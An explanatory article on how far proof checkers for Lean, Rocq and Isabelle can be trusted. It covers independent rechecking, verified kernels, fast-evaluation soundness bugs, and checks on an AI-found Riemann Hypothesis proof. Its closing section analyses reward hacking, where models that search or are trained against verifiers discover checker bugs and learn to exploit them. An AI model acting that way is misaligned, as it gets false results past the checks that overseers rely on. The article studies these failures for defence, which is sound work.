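Lean runs tactics and other user code alongside its kernel, so rechecking starts by separating the proof from the code that built it. An exporter program writes the finished axioms, definitions and proof terms to a file that contains no executable code. An independent checker then checks every declaration in the file, including the library lemmas that the proof uses.

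Lean's documentation recommends the comparator tool for high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards and proofs from unaligned AI. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it checks the export with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both, and compares the theorem with a statement the user supplied. The user still has to trust that statement and the sandbox.

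Exported data can also be false. For each inductive type, the file records facts that Lean has worked out, such as how recursion over the type computes. A checker that copies those facts without deriving them again could accept a file in which somebody has changed them. The Rust checker kiota derives two kinds of these facts itself, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

External checkers can't fully recheck some proofs. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) relies on 25 large computations that Lean's interpreter carries out outside the kernel. Checkers such as lean4lean don't support this feature, so they could check the rest of the proof only if the 25 results were assumed as axioms.

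### Thirty-six checkers in the Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, the public site that hosts the tests for Lean's kernel bugs, runs different checkers on the same exported proofs. In late November 2026 it covered 36 checkers written in 14 programming languages, including COBOL and TeX. Its test suite had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that uses something it doesn't support.

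| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 0 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 0 | 148 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 0 | 143 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 | 0 | 144 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 | 0 | 144 | 9.6 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 | 2 | 116 | Did not finish |

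The fastest checker took 63 seconds to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so rechecking a large library is fast enough to do routinely.

Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel accepted none, but the suite includes tests for bugs that the kernel's developers have since fixed, so its score is weak evidence about bugs that nobody has found. The suite also keeps growing. An older copy of the Arena's page on *sonanoda*, a variant of nanoda, shows only 49 invalid proofs. Anyone can download the tests and work on a checker until it passes them, so a perfect score shows only that the checker handles the cases already in the suite.

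An AI agent wrote all of vow-lean-kernel. The Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet the checker accepted two of the invalid proofs. The phrase describes how the checker is supposed to work, and no theorem backs it.

### Why the error rates don't multiply

*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the usual argument for several checkers, that people have written Lean's kernel in several languages and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one bad proof in a million.

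The Arena's results don't fit that assumption. Six checkers, written in Rust, C++, Lean, Fortran and Vow, accept the same invalid proof, which, judging by its name, concerns the recursion rules for nested types. The checkers' names suggest that they come from four projects, two of which produced two checkers each. One checker from each project accepts 2, 2, 3 and 4 of the 97 invalid proofs. If these four checkers' errors were independent, the chance that all four would share at least one would be about 1 in 19,000.

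The general reason is that some mistakes are easier to make than others. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen checker accepts a particular bad proof. For two checkers chosen independently:

```
P(both accept)  =  average of q²  =  (average of q)² + variance of q
```

Multiplying the two error rates gives only the term (average of q)², where q is the fraction of checkers that accept a given bad proof. Suppose that 98 out of 100 bad proofs get past no checker, while each of the other two gets past half the checkers. The average error rate is 1 percent, so multiplication predicts that a pair of checkers will both accept 1 bad proof in 10,000. The true figure is 2 percent × ½ × ½, or 1 in 200.

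Checkers are more likely to have the same bugs when they share code. lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel, and the Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably has some of the same bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Even checkers with no code in common implement the same rules, and if Lean's rules were inconsistent, a checker that implemented them correctly would accept a proof of False.

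The calculation also assumes that bad proofs occur at random. A model that searches for a false proof needs to find only one that every checker accepts, however rare such proofs are. The checkers don't have to share a bug. The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda by combining a different fault in each.

Using several checkers still makes a false proof harder to construct, because the same proof has to get past all of them. An up-to-date nanoda, for example, would have rejected the Collatz refutation. Nobody can reliably measure how much harder each additional checker makes it, but one with separate code and authors should add more difficulty than a variant of one already in use.

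### Lean4Lean, MetaRocq and Candle

A proof about the checker could rule out a whole class of bugs without anyone thinking of the right test. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly for this purpose, because Lean can state and prove theorems about Lean programs. He acknowledged that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker.

Full verification would need two theorems:

1. If the checker accepts a declaration, the declaration obeys Lean's typing rules.
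2. Nobody can prove False with those rules.

Carneiro has formalized the rules and proved the first theorem for parts of the kernel. The second has been proved on paper by interpreting Lean's types as sets, but as of 2025 nobody had formalized that proof. The first theorem would be valuable on its own, since most of Lean's 2026 bugs were missing checks. If the kernel fails to check an argument, an attempt to prove that everything it accepts obeys the rules should fail at that point. The proof would expose a bug only if it covered the feature involved, which for the Collatz bug is nested inductive types.

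MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, does similar work for Rocq. Its developers defined a large part of Rocq's logic in Rocq and wrote a type checker that they proved correct for that part. They assume that every well-typed term finishes computing, which implies consistency, and that the guard checker behaves properly. Several of the bugs found in 2026 were in Rocq's guard checker, so MetaRocq's theorem would not have excluded them.

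Candle, a version of HOL Light, goes furthest. Its developers proved in HOL4 that it produces only theorems that follow from the rules of higher-order logic. They compiled it with the verified CakeML compiler, so the result applies to the machine code that runs. The result also covers users' scripts, so Candle has no counterpart to the OCaml features that let scripts bypass HOL Light's kernel.

| Checker | What the proof covers | Assumption about the logic | Other things to trust |
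|---|---|---|---|
| lean4lean | Parts of the checker follow the formal rules | The rules are consistent | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime; hardware |
| MetaRocq | A checker for a large part of Rocq | Well-typed terms finish computing; the guard checker is correct | Rocq's kernel, the compiler for the extracted program; hardware |
| Candle | The whole prover, down to machine code | A set theory strong enough to interpret higher-order logic | HOL4's kernel, the model of the processor; hardware |

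Every row includes the prover that checked the proof about the checker. This is less circular than it looks, because the prover's kernel only has to check a proof written by people who want the checker to be correct, and kernel bugs seldom hide an honest mistake. The verified checker can then be used on proofs whose author may be looking for bugs.

Candle is easier to verify partly because HOL Light's logic is much simpler than Lean's. The complexity of Lean's logic also helps explain why a complete proof about its kernel takes so long.

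### The assumption Gödel's theorem leaves in place

No such project can prove everything a user would like. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If a checker accepts every valid Lean proof, then proving in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that the checker never accepts a proof of False would also prove that Lean is consistent. That could happen only if Lean were inconsistent.

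A soundness proof for a Lean checker can get around this in three ways. It can show only that the checker follows the rules, leaving their consistency as a separate matter. It can assume something stronger, as MetaRocq does. Or it can cover a checker that rejects some valid proofs, such as those using universes above a fixed level. This last option needs no new axiom, because Lean with more universes can build a model of Lean with fewer. Any particular proof uses only finitely many levels, so the limit can be set high enough to include it.

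The assumption behind Lean is well understood. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from earlier results by Werner and Carneiro, which show that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the claim that infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Most set theorists regard the extra claim as safe, though it is stronger than ordinary mathematics usually needs.

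A consistent system can still prove false theorems. ZFC plus the statement "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent if ZFC is, but it proves a statement that almost everyone thinks is false. Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove the stronger result that Lean and ZFC with those cardinals prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them. If Lean proved the twin prime conjecture, for example, a mathematician who accepts those axioms would have to accept it too.

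Bresolin and Mamino have formalized in Lean the direction from set theory to Lean. The other direction, which justifies trust in a Lean proof, uses Carneiro's model, which exists on paper. They point out that formalizing this model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle for set theory, would give a verified Lean checker there. It could also make it possible to translate Lean proofs into set-theoretic ones. A translated proof would no longer depend on Lean's rules being right, whereas a proof checked only by ordinary Lean checkers would, however many were used.

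### Seventeen million lines

The largest test of both remedies began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, far more than anyone could read. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

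One day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean issued a joint statement. Mint quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, which the Russian site ixbt.com summarized in *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). unwire.hk's report and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* give more details.

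| Check | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 | unwire.hk |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 | *Гипотеза Римана* |
| nanoda, full export | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads | Xataka |
| con-leche, full export | Accepted | unwire.hk |
| con-ron, export | Accepted | Mint |
| Official kernel, full export | Still running on 22 November | *Гипотеза Римана* |

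The unfinished check is not evidence of a problem. If nanoda kept all 80 threads busy, it used about 37 hours of processor time. The official kernel takes roughly twice as long as nanoda on Mathlib, so it might need three days to check the whole file on a single thread.

TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same proof file, and Xataka reports that an isolated rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte. These matches practically rule out a hardware error or a tampered build, but they don't protect against a kernel bug, because everyone ran the same kernel. Acceptance by lean4lean adds only a little protection because lean4lean has its origins in that kernel, while acceptance by nanoda adds considerably more.

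All of this concerns whether the proof is valid. Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis, and Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced a formal statement of it, well before the proof existed. In words, Mathlib's definition is:

```
for every complex number s:
  if    zeta(s) = 0
  and   s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
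  and   s is not 1
  then  the real part of s is 1/2
```

The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros. The condition on 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at that point, but a Lean function must return a value everywhere. Two comparison tools confirmed that the library's five main theorems match the intended statements, but they can't check whether Mathlib's `zeta` is the function mathematicians mean. The best evidence that it is comes from the theory people have built on it, including Loeffler and Stoll's proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which uses closely related functions. Some of that work would probably have failed if the definition were wrong.

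According to the joint statement, as Mint reports it, con-leche and con-ron have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. No proof in Lean could establish this without qualification for a checker that handles all of Lean. The formal proofs must therefore rely on an extra assumption, leave the consistency of the rules open, or apply to a checker that rejects some valid input. There seems to be no published account of which is the case.

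The Arena's results are compatible with the claim, since neither checker accepted any of the 97 invalid proofs. Each declined three of them, along with six valid ones, including the export of Cedar, the authorization language. A verified checker should decline what its soundness proof doesn't cover, though several unverified checkers did equally well on the invalid proofs. One of the Arena's valid tests is also called con-leche and is probably an export of the checker's own code and proofs. If it is, the argument for con-leche doesn't rest on a single kernel, because the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept the file.

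The proof presumably doesn't cover everything that runs. con-leche is written in Lean, and Lean's compiler is unverified. con-ron is written in Rust, and as with any Rust program, a proof about it has the problem of connecting the code to a formal model. Candle has no such gap, but it can't read Lean proofs.

Even so, the checks are very strong evidence for the Riemann Hypothesis. An accidental mistake somewhere in the 17 million lines would have to get past the official kernel, nanoda and two checkers with soundness proofs. A deliberate deception would need a single proof that gets past all four, and nobody has reported any sign of one. Sutherland told Scientific American, as quoted by Xataka, that the chance that something is wrong is "approximately zero". The assumption about Lean's rules also matters less here than for most theorems. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every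 whole number passes a certain computable test, and if a number failed, Lean could prove that too. Lean can therefore prove a false claim of this kind only if its rules are inconsistent.

The wider mathematical community is only starting to study the ideas. Unwire.hk reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explaining the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

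### Two solvers on the same condition

The nearest equivalent for Dafny or Verus would be to send each verification condition to two solvers and accept it only if both return "unsat". Boogie can use cvc5 in place of Z3, and Why3, another verification platform, works with many solvers. Winterer and colleagues used disagreements between Z3 and CVC4 to find solver bugs, so a second solver would catch some wrong answers.

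Using a second solver takes more work than rechecking a Lean proof. nanoda only has to check a finished proof, whereas the second solver has to find its own. If it fails to prove a condition that Z3 proves, the team must either rewrite the annotations or trust Z3 alone.

Both solvers would also receive the same formula, so any error in Dafny's front end or in Boogie would affect both. A second solver would therefore have caught none of the ten soundness bugs that Dafny fixed in recent releases. Solvers can share mistakes too, for example if their developers interpret an unclear part of the input standard in the same way.

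A proper counterpart to nanoda would be a second implementation of Dafny, with its own parser, translator and condition generator. Nezamabadi and colleagues' verified generator could serve as part of one for the small subset of Dafny it supports. Comparing its results with Boogie's on the same programs could expose errors in the conditions either one generates, though both would have to give Dafny programs the same meaning, including whether a new array starts with known values.

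## What fast evaluation adds to a prover's trusted base

Some proofs need a lot of calculation, which a kernel does slowly. Provers therefore offer faster ways to compute, and the fastest rely on a compiler far larger than the kernel. Users can easily overlook this because the finished theorem looks the same either way.

A project known for its tiny kernel can still depend on a compiler. Flyspeck was carried out mainly in HOL Light, but according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), it also used Isabelle to export definitions as ML programs, run them, and bring the results back as theorems. For that part, readers also have to trust a code generator and an ML compiler.

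### Proving that 97 is prime by running a program

Computational reflection replaces a long proof with a calculation. The user first writes a procedure, such as this test for prime numbers:

```
test n  =  true    if n ≥ 2 and no d with d ≥ 2 and d·d ≤ n divides n
           false   otherwise
```

The user then proves once that the test is reliable:

```
test_sound:  for every n, if test n = true then n is prime
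```

The proof is short. If n were a product of two numbers that are both at least 2, the square of the smaller one would be at most n, so the test would have tried it and returned false. After that, the whole proof that 97 is prime is:

```
test_sound 97 refl
```

`refl` proves that anything equals itself, but here it has to prove `test 97 = true`. Lean and Rocq allow this because, if two statements compute to the same thing, a proof of one is a proof of the other. For example, a proof of 2 = 2 is also a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 (Melquiond, 2026, *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*). The kernel therefore runs the test. It divides 97 by each number from 2 to 9, gets the remainders 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 6, 1 and 7, and stops because 10 · 10 is more than 97. The result is true, so the statement becomes `true = true`, which `refl` proves.

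The proof that 9,973 is prime looks the same, although the kernel has to do 98 divisions instead of 8. None of those divisions appears in the stored proof.

A mistake in the test can't do harm, because `test_sound` would then be false and its proof would fail. But the theorem describes a mathematical function, and the conclusion about 97 also depends on the machine computing that function correctly. If the machine returned "true" for `test 91`, the prover would accept that 91 is prime, although it is 7 · 13.

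### Ordinary reduction and Rocq's faster evaluators

The safest way to run the test is with the kernel's ordinary reduction, which unfolds definitions one step at a time. This adds nothing to the trusted base, since the kernel already uses the same code to compare types. Lean's `decide` tactic works this way by default.

Ordinary reduction is good at avoiding unnecessary computation but much worse at running a long program to the end. In Rocq's basic natural numbers, the factorial of 15 is a chain of more than a trillion successors, too long for a computer to usefully write out. As Melquiond explains, the kernel can still confirm that `fact 15` equals `15 * fact 14`, because unfolding the left side once gives the right side.

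Rocq's kernel includes a virtual machine for running long programs, and users call it with `vm_compute`. It translates a definition into bytecode, a compact set of instructions, and runs that on a modified version of OCaml's bytecode interpreter. Grégoire and Leroy introduced the method in *A compiled implementation of strong reduction* (2002) and proved it correct for a core language. The proof doesn't cover everything the developers have since built on the method, and many of Rocq's critical bugs have been in its fast evaluators.

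Another command, `native_compute`, translates the definition into OCaml and has the ordinary OCaml compiler turn it into machine code. Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire (2011), in *Full reduction at full throttle*, compared all three methods on a 64-bit machine:

| Computation | Ordinary reduction | Virtual machine | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas–Lehmer primality test | 10 min 10 s | 29.8 s | 8.5 s |
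| Checking a tautology | 4 min 53 s | 22.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Solving every position of a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube | Out of memory | 15.6 s | 4.5 s |
| Main computation for the four colour theorem | Not tested | 3 h 7 min | 35 min |

The Lucas–Lehmer test is related to the test above but faster, and it applies to numbers of the form 2^p − 1, where p is an odd prime. It starts with 4 and repeatedly squares the last value and subtracts 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 2^p − 1. The number is prime exactly if the value after p − 2 rounds is 0. For 31, where p is 5, the values are 4, 14, 8 and 0.

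On this test, the virtual machine was about 20 times as fast as ordinary reduction, and compiled code was 3.5 times as fast as the virtual machine. So most of the speedup came from the smaller of the two additions to the trusted base. These timings are from 2011, but they show why people who run large computations don't want to go back to ordinary reduction.

Boespflug and his co-authors acknowledge that with `native_compute`, the compiler's "entire code enters the trusted base". They add that a prover written in OCaml already depends on that compiler. It does, but `native_compute` adds a different kind of dependence. Everyone runs the same compiled kernel, so a compiler bug that affects it has a good chance of being noticed. With `native_compute`, the compiler also has to translate new code for each proof, and the proof's author chooses that code.

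The method also relies on details of OCaml's memory layout that ordinary programs never use. Proofs contain variables with no known value, and a compiled program can't calculate with those. Boespflug and colleagues represent such a variable as a function that collects the arguments it receives. They change a tag in memory to distinguish it from a real function, and later read the arguments from fixed positions in memory. If a new version of OCaml arranged memory differently, the evaluator could go wrong even if the compiler worked correctly.

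Rocq's proof terms mark where they use either evaluator, but neither evaluator adds an axiom, so `Print Assumptions` doesn't show that a theorem depends on the virtual machine or the OCaml compiler. Floating-point arithmetic is an exception. According to Rocq's manual, the command lists the floating-point primitives as axioms, and the fast evaluators rely on the processor following the IEEE 754 standard.

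### Compiled evaluation in Lean and Isabelle

Lean's `native_decide` compiles a decision procedure for a proposition, runs it, and accepts the proposition if the procedure returns `true`. Users then have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. Lean also lets programmers attach a faster implementation to a definition, often in C, without proving that the two agree. Users have to trust this code too, because the compiled program runs it in place of the definition the kernel reasons about.

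Anyone can add more replacements, so this part of the trusted base has no fixed limit. Carneiro (2025) wrote in *ofReduceBool and all that* that users of `native_decide` trust "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". He considered the record Lean then kept of native evaluation almost useless, except for confirming that a proof hadn't used any.

That record was a general axiom that the compiler is, in effect, correct, and the kernel called the compiler while checking the proof. For a time the record was incomplete. Carneiro (2023) showed in *soundness bug* that a native result could affect a proof without any axiom appearing in the list.

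Lean 4.29 replaced the general axiom with one for each computation. Breitner (2026) explained in *Heads up* that the tactic runs the computation itself and, if the answer is true, adds an axiom stating that result. For the example above, the axiom would be `test 97 = true`. The kernel no longer needs the compiler. A reader can jump from the axiom to the tactic that created it, but the axiom still doesn't record which replacement code ran.

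Isabelle's logic has no built-in rule for computation, so a calculation has to produce an equation as a theorem. Isabelle's tutorial on code generation describes three ways to do this. `code_simp` rewrites the expression with proved equations and needs no extra trust. `normalization` is faster but relies on much more code. `eval`, the fastest, runs a compiled ML program.

With `eval`, users have to trust the code generator, the ML system and the generator's settings, which can map an Isabelle function to an existing ML function. The tutorial warns against using such mappings "frivolously", because soundness depends on them. The ML system can also have bugs. *Invited talk at Malinca Kickoff-Meeting in Paris* (2025), a page of Isabelle news, reports that a December 2025 release candidate updated Poly/ML to fix a serious fault in right-shifting large integers. An `eval` proof that used this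 operation could have relied on a wrong number.

`eval` has been in Isabelle since *added evaluation oracle* (Haftmann, 2006) introduced it. An oracle is a function outside the kernel whose answers Isabelle accepts as theorems. Isabelle tracks oracles, so a user can check whether a theorem depends on one. Avoiding `eval` is harder because, according to *A suggestion* (Eberl, 2020), the alternative, `code_simp`, is often several orders of magnitude slower, and too slow in most cases.

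| How the procedure runs | Extra code to trust | Record in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel reduction; Isabelle's `code_simp` | None beyond the kernel | None needed |
| Rocq's `vm_compute` | Bytecode compiler and interpreter | A mark in the proof term, but no axiom |
| Rocq's `native_compute` | Translation to OCaml, OCaml's compiler and runtime | A mark in the proof term, but no axiom |
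| Lean's `native_decide` | Lean's compiler and runtime, all replacement code | One axiom for each computation |
| Isabelle's `eval` | Code generator and its settings, the ML system | Dependence on an oracle |

### SAT certificates and bv_decide

Lean's `bv_decide` is the most useful everyday example of compiled evaluation for people who verify software. It proves statements about machine words, such as the 32-bit integers in a Rust program.

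Suppose x is a signed 8-bit integer and the claim is that −x ≥ 0 whenever x < 0. A SAT solver handles only formulas over true-or-false variables, so the tactic turns the claim into a formula with eight of them, one for each bit of x, and runs the solver to find values that violate the claim. The solver finds 10000000, which stands for −128. The machine negates a number by flipping every bit and adding 1, which in this case gives 10000000 again, so −128 is its own negation and the claim is false.

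If the user excludes −128, no violation exists, and the solver returns a certificate. A checker written in Lean then checks the certificate. If it returns true, the formula has no solution, by a theorem proved about the checker. This theorem plays the same role as `test_sound`, with the checker in place of the primality test. SMTCoq uses the same pattern for solver certificates in Rocq.

Nobody has to trust the SAT solver, because a checker checks its certificates. But certificates can be very long, so Lean runs the checker as compiled code and adds an axiom for the result. The theorem that the checker is correct doesn't help if the compiler translates the checker wrongly.

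According to Lean's reference manual, `bv_decide` is generally trustworthy, but general use of native evaluation can produce invalid proofs. `bv_decide` and `native_decide` rely on the same compiler, but `bv_decide` always runs the same checker, which Lean's developers have examined. With `native_decide`, whoever writes the proof can choose the program, and can search for one that the compiler translates incorrectly.

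### An arithmetic bug in the kernel

Fast evaluation can lead to errors in proof checking even for users who never ask for it. In 2022, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof because of an error in its large-number arithmetic, which runs as compiled code.

The kernel was at fault, because this arithmetic is part of how it checks any proof. A list of axioms could not have revealed the problem, since the kernel treats the answer as an ordinary calculation. A second checker could have revealed it if that checker had its own arithmetic code or worked from the definitions.

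The shortcut is still hard to give up because, if the kernel stored numbers as chains of successors, even a seven-digit number would need millions of steps. Testing the compiled operations against their definitions is a better remedy than removing them, especially if the tests cover edge cases such as zero and numbers near the limit of what fits in a machine word.

### A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime

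In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reported a fault in a layer beneath the proofs. Its author tested lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib that de Moura had presented as a success. lean-zip's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input under a gigabyte gives back the original.

The author removed the theorems and documentation so that evidence of verification would not lead the AI agent testing the code to give up. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory faults in the verified code. They also found that the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, could run out of memory because it used a size stated in the file without checking it.

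They also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. When a program requests a block of memory, the runtime adds some space for bookkeeping. It didn't check whether the total still fitted in a machine word, so the total for an enormous request could wrap around to a tiny number. The program could then write past the end of the block.

The kernel was not at fault, and the theorem about compression remained true. The theorem is about Lean functions, and it applies to the compiled program only if the runtime executes them correctly. Testing the compiled program with tools that detect writes outside allocated memory exposed the overflow, which rechecking the proof could not have done.

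Such a fault can matter even to someone who only wants a mathematical theorem, because `native_decide` uses the same runtime, and a memory error there could change the answer that a proof depends on. Another fault in Lean's runtime did lead to a proof of False, one of the three that Selsam reported.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The bogus proof that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 relied on a string-slicing function whose compiled replacement disagreed with its definition. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

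Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the slice was empty, while native evaluation could prove that it wasn't. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The company found the fault while trying out a code review method with GPT-5.6.

In this case, Lean's kernel worked correctly, but the proof it checked included a false axiom, `native_decide`'s claim about the string. Lean's editor still showed the blue marks that indicate a checked proof, because those marks don't rule out extra axioms. The command `#print axioms` exposed the problem by listing the native axiom next to Lean's three standard ones.

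The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining discrepancy after five days. The string function is only one of many with compiled replacements, and any of these could differ from its definition in some unusual case.

### Verified evaluation in Candle

Provers can keep much of the speed if somebody proves the evaluator correct. In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) added a fast evaluator to Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, and extended Candle's soundness proof to cover it.

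Calculation is especially slow in provers of this family, because every step has to go through the rules of inference. The number 5 is an expression built from binary digits:

```
5  =  Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0))
```

Even a simple addition requires finding lemmas that match the digits, applying them one at a time, and rebuilding the expression after each step. Candle's evaluator instead converts the expression once into a simple internal form, calculates the answer using ordinary machine arithmetic for the numbers, converts the answer back, and returns an equation between the original expression and the answer.

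The soundness proof shows that every equation the evaluator returns has a proof using only the ordinary rules, which Candle never has to construct. The evaluator must still check that symbols such as + have their usual meaning, since a user could have defined them differently, so it requires the user to supply theorems stating the expected equations, such as 0 + n = n.

Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, copied the evaluator into HOL4 with minor changes. They measured it on two parts of the CakeML compiler, which HOL4 runs inside its logic:

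| Computation in HOL4 | Earlier method | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML's type inference | About 2 hours | Less than 1 second |
| CakeML's compiler back end | About 14.5 hours | About 45 minutes |

The type-inference figure excludes a preparation step of under two minutes, in which HOL4 translates the functions into the evaluator's simple language. The translation code runs outside the kernel and proves each translation correct, so it does not have to be trusted.

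The evaluator makes the kernels of both Candle and HOL4 larger. Candle users don't have to trust any more code as a result, because the soundness proof covers the addition down to the machine instructions. HOL4 users get a weaker assurance, since the proof is about Candle's version. They have to trust that HOL4's copy is faithful and that HOL4's ML system does the arithmetic correctly.

### Fast code that only gives hints

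Another approach, which involves no oracle, is to let compiled code search for an answer and have the kernel check it. The Isabelle tutorial gives division as an example. Compiled code computes the quotient, and Isabelle checks it by multiplying it by the divisor. If the quotient were wrong, the product would not match the dividend and the proof would fail.

Primality can work the same way, with a certificate that Vaughan Pratt described in 1975. For 97, the certificate contains the number 5 and the prime factors of 96, which are 2 and 3. The kernel checks three remainders:

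```
5^96 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97
5^48 leaves remainder 96, not 1          (48 = 96 / 2)
5^32 leaves remainder 35, not 1          (32 = 96 / 3)
```

Together these show that the powers of 5 leave 96 different remainders when divided by 97 before they repeat. That is possible only if no number from 1 to 96 shares a factor greater than 1 with 97, so 97 is prime.

For a small prime, trial division is as easy as checking a certificate, but for a 100-digit prime it would take about 10^50 divisions. Checking a certificate would take only thousands of multiplications, which a kernel can manage. Finding the certificate may be difficult, because it requires factoring the number just below the prime.

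This works only for problems with short certificates. Proving the four colour theorem requires checking many cases, and no known certificate avoids that work. For such proofs, users can wait for the kernel, trust a faster evaluator, or prove such an evaluator correct.

### Projects that ban compiled evaluation

A project can also forbid compiled evaluation. Lean's manual says that external checkers can't fully check proofs that use it, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

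In *Linter for native_decide* (May 2025), Rothgang pointed out that Mathlib's automated checks did not stop contributors from using the banned tactic. He wrote a linter, a program that flags unwanted code, the same day. Damiano Testa asked whether it should look for the axiom instead of the tactic, since the axiom was the source of the risk.

Checking for the axiom is more reliable than searching the file for `native_decide`, because other tactics can call native evaluation without using that word. In Rocq, a project would have to search proof terms for the marks left by the fast evaluators, since `Print Assumptions` doesn't report them.

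The ban burdens some projects more than others. A library of pure mathematics can usually replace a native computation with a slower one or a better argument. A team that verifies cryptographic code would also lose `bv_decide`, and might reasonably allow that tactic while rejecting every other native axiom.

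## What changes when a model searches for anything that passes

Honest authors seldom hit a soundness bug in a way that hides one of their own mistakes, but a model that keeps submitting proofs until one passes gives the same bug many more chances. If a checker accepts a wrong attempt with probability q, it rejects N independent wrong attempts in a row with probability (1 − q)^N, so:

```
P(at least one false acceptance)  =  1 − (1 − q)^N  ≈  1 − e^(−qN)
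```

Suppose that a model works on 1,000 goals and finds a genuine proof for 300 of them, while the other 700 are false or too hard for it. Suppose also that q is one in a million. All these numbers are made up, but they show how much depends on how long the model keeps trying the 700:

| Attempts on each remaining goal | Expected false acceptances | Share of accepted proofs that are false |
|---|---|---|
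| 1 | 0.0007 | 1 in 430,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1 in 430 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 2 percent |
| 100,000 | 67 | 18 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 442 | 60 percent |

An accepted proof is also more likely to be false when the goal is harder. If each attempt has probability p of being a genuine proof and probability q of being a false one that the checker accepts, the first accepted attempt is false with probability of roughly q / (p + q). When q is one in a million, that is about 1 in 100,000 if p is 0.1, but one half if p is also one in a million. For a false theorem, p is zero, so any accepted proof is false. A proof of an open problem found after a very long search therefore deserves more suspicion than a proof of a routine lemma from the same model, even if the same checker accepted both.

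### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula treats attempts as independent, but a model's attempts resemble one another, so it tends to hit a given flaw either often or never. If a checker has one chance in 1,000 of containing a flaw that the model triggers once in 1,000 attempts, and is otherwise perfect, the average q is still one in a million. But in 999 cases out of 1,000 the model never gets a false proof accepted, and in the remaining case 100,000 attempts per goal would produce accepted false proofs for practically all of the 700 goals. A clean record with one model is therefore weak evidence about another model that writes different kinds of proofs.

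Training breaks the assumption more seriously, because it rewards whatever worked before. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on Dafny and on Nagini, a verifier for Python. For each task, their method runs a group of up to eight episodes, subtracts the group's average reward from each episode's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the weight that training gives to what the model did in that episode. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, a single success in a group of eight would get a weight of about 2.5, while each of five successes would get about 0.75. A false acceptance is therefore reinforced most strongly on a task where every honest attempt failed, and q rises during training.

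The settings that Ma and colleagues report imply roughly 14,000 to 47,000 episodes for each main run of their largest model, with about two submissions per episode. If one submission in a million were falsely accepted, such a run would have at most a 9 percent chance of encountering a false acceptance. If one did occur, training could reinforce it. Rute (2025) notes in *A better Lean checker* that such behavior, usually called "reward hacking", requires no devious plan, because a model can stumble on a bug while trying millions of things and then learn to exploit it again.

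### The cheapest flaw within reach

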